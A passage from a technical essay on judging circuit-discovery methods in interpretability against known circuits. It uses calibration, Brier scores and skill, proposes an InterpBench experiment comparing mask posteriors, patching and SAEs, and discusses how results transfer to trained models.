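A method is calibrated if its probabilities match how often edges are in the known circuit. If it gives 200 edges a probability of 0.8, about 160 of them should be in the circuit. If only 100 are, the method is overconfident. If the edges were independent, the number for a calibrated method would usually fall between 149 and 171. Edges in one network are rarely independent, so researchers should estimate this range by resampling whole networks.

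The check also needs a complete answer key. Suppose 160 of the 200 edges belong to the circuit, but a hand-derived key lists only 120 of them. A perfectly calibrated method would then appear to be right 60% of the time instead of 80%.

The Brier score measures the average squared error of the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} (p_e - y_e)^2$$

where $p_e$ is the probability for edge $e$, and $y_e$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better. Consider two methods that rank five edges identically:

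| Edge | In the circuit? | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 3 | No | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 5 | No | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Both methods have an AUROC of 5/6, because only edges 3 and 4 are in the wrong order. Both also have a precision and recall of 2/3 when their top three edges are selected. But Method 1 has a better Brier score, 0.156 compared with 0.255 for Method 2. Method 1's probabilities add up to 2.8 expected circuit edges, close to the true number of 3, while Method 2's add up to 4.4. Five edges are too few to establish that a method is calibrated, but the same pattern over many networks would be strong evidence.

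Calibration isn't sufficient either. A method that gave all five edges a probability of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated, because three of the five are in the circuit, but it wouldn't help anyone find those three. Its Brier score would be 0.24, worse than Method 1's and better than Method 2's.

The share of edges in the circuit also affects what counts as a good score. If a circuit contains 20 of a network's 1,000 edges, a method that gives every edge a probability of 0 has a Brier score of only 0.02. Researchers can correct for this by comparing the score with that of a constant prediction:

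$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{BS}}{\mathrm{BS}_{\text{constant}}}$$

In the five-edge example, the skill is 0.35 for Method 1 and −0.06 for Method 2.

Neither InterpBench nor MIB reports calibration. InterpBench compares methods by AUROC, and MIB uses AUROC for the model whose circuit is known and faithfulness for the others. Nam, Campbell and colleagues compared their GFlowNet with an exact posterior over masks, which tested whether the sampler was accurate, not whether the posterior agreed with a known mechanism.

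### When several circuits are correct

An answer key that lists only one circuit is unfair if others are equally correct. In the earlier three-component network, AC and BC are the smallest circuits that work. With a prior inclusion probability of 0.2 and $\beta = 2$, each has a posterior probability of 0.43. If the key lists only AC, the posterior's inclusion probabilities have a Brier score of 0.17. A method that assigns probability 1 to AC scores 0, and one that assigns probability 1 to BC scores 0.67, although BC works just as well.

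A better key lists the whole set $K$ of correct circuits and gives credit for their total probability:

$$T = \sum_{m \in K} P(m)$$

The posterior scores 0.86, and both methods that assign all their probability to one circuit score 1. Scoring this way solves the problem of the arbitrary key, but it doesn't penalise a method for missing an alternative, so researchers would also need to check how each method divides its probability within $K$. AC and BC perform equally well and have equal priors, so each should get half. The posterior passes this check, and the other two methods fail it.

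Another option is to score predictions about new ablations. If a method assigns all its probability to the circuit containing only A and C, it predicts that removing A will destroy the behaviour. This prediction is wrong, because B takes over. A known mechanism determines the result of every such test, so researchers can score these predictions without deciding which circuit is correct.

### An experiment with three methods

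Researchers could use InterpBench networks to compare a mask posterior, activation patching and SAE-based circuits directly:

1. Divide the networks into a tuning set and a test set, keeping similar programs together so that a method can't succeed by recognising a program.
2. Give all three methods the same inputs. Take replacement values from other inputs, because the known circuits are most reliable for this kind of intervention.
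3. For the posterior, run every mask and compute the inclusion probability of each component. Choose $\beta$ and the prior on the tuning set.
4. For patching, measure the effect $s$ of each component and convert it to a probability, $\sigma(a + bs)$. Fit $a$ and $b$ on the tuning set.
5. For the SAEs, add up the absolute effects of each component's features and its error node, then convert the total in the same way.
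6. On the test set, compare AUROC, skill and calibration, along with the number of forward passes.

Without the conversion in steps 4 and 5, the posterior could win just because it was the only method designed to produce probabilities.

Exact posteriors would often be feasible to compute. A two-layer network for the "x" program, with four heads and an MLP in each layer, has 10 components and therefore 1,024 masks. The indirect-object network has 30 components and about 1.1 billion masks, so estimating its posterior would probably require a sampler.

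The prior would strongly affect the Brier score. In the "x" network, two of the 10 components belong to the circuit. Under a uniform prior, the posterior could give those two a probability of 1 and leave the eight irrelevant ones at 0.5. The ranking would be perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but the Brier score would be 0.20, worse than the 0.16 from giving every component a probability of 0.2. With a prior of 0.2 for each component, the irrelevant ones would stay at 0.2 and the Brier score would fall to 0.03.

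On networks with a single circuit, converted patching scores might do as well as the posterior with much less compute. The posterior should have a clearer advantage when two heads can replace each other, because noising either one alone has no effect. Researchers could train such networks with the InterpBench method by starting from a program that computes the same answer in two ways.

Gupta and colleagues left SAEs out of their tests because each network performs one small task and has too few features for a meaningful result. For that comparison, they suggest training networks that implement many circuits at once.

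### From built networks to trained ones

Gupta and colleagues argue that their benchmark is a minimum standard, because a method that can't find the circuit in a small single-task network won't give faithful results in a large language model. They also found that their InterpBench networks respond to circuit discovery much as ordinary networks do. When they ablated everything outside the circuits ACDC found and compared accuracy across thresholds, the InterpBench networks followed ordinary networks more closely than Tracr networks did.

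Gao and colleagues used a circuit in a weight-sparse model to predict the mistake on long lists, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is another argument for transfer, because it shows that understanding a mechanism in an unusual network can help researchers correctly predict how ordinary ones behave, at least on a simple task.

MIB's results challenge the idea that recovering a known circuit is a minimum standard for a method. Patching each edge separately did worse than random on the known circuit, but had the best score for GPT-2 small on the same task. Across MIB's ten original methods, the correlation between their rankings by AUROC on the known circuit and by CMD on GPT-2 small is −0.08, or 0.29 if patching each edge separately is excluded.

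Part of the disagreement may come from the measures rather than the networks. AUROC measures which edges a method ranks highly, whereas CMD measures how the resulting circuits behave. Mueller and colleagues also suggest that exact patching may have performed worse because it required so much compute that they had to use fewer examples. Reporting CMD for the known circuit too would help separate these explanations.

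Built networks also lack some features that make trained ones difficult to interpret. They have one task, so components don't have to serve several mechanisms. InterpBench trains components outside the circuit to have no effect on the answer, which rules out the kind of backup heads found in GPT-2 small. A method could do well on every InterpBench network without having to recognise two interchangeable circuits.

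Calibration may transfer even less well than rankings, because it depends on how common circuit components are. Suppose a patching result is 16 times as likely for a component in the circuit as for one outside it. If 20% of components belong to the circuit, a component with this result has a 0.8 probability of being in it. If only 0.2% do, the probability is 0.03. A researcher who tuned a method on small networks and applied it unchanged to a large one would be badly overconfident. Adjusting the prior would correct this only if the researcher had a good estimate of the circuit's size and the factor of 16 still held in the larger network.
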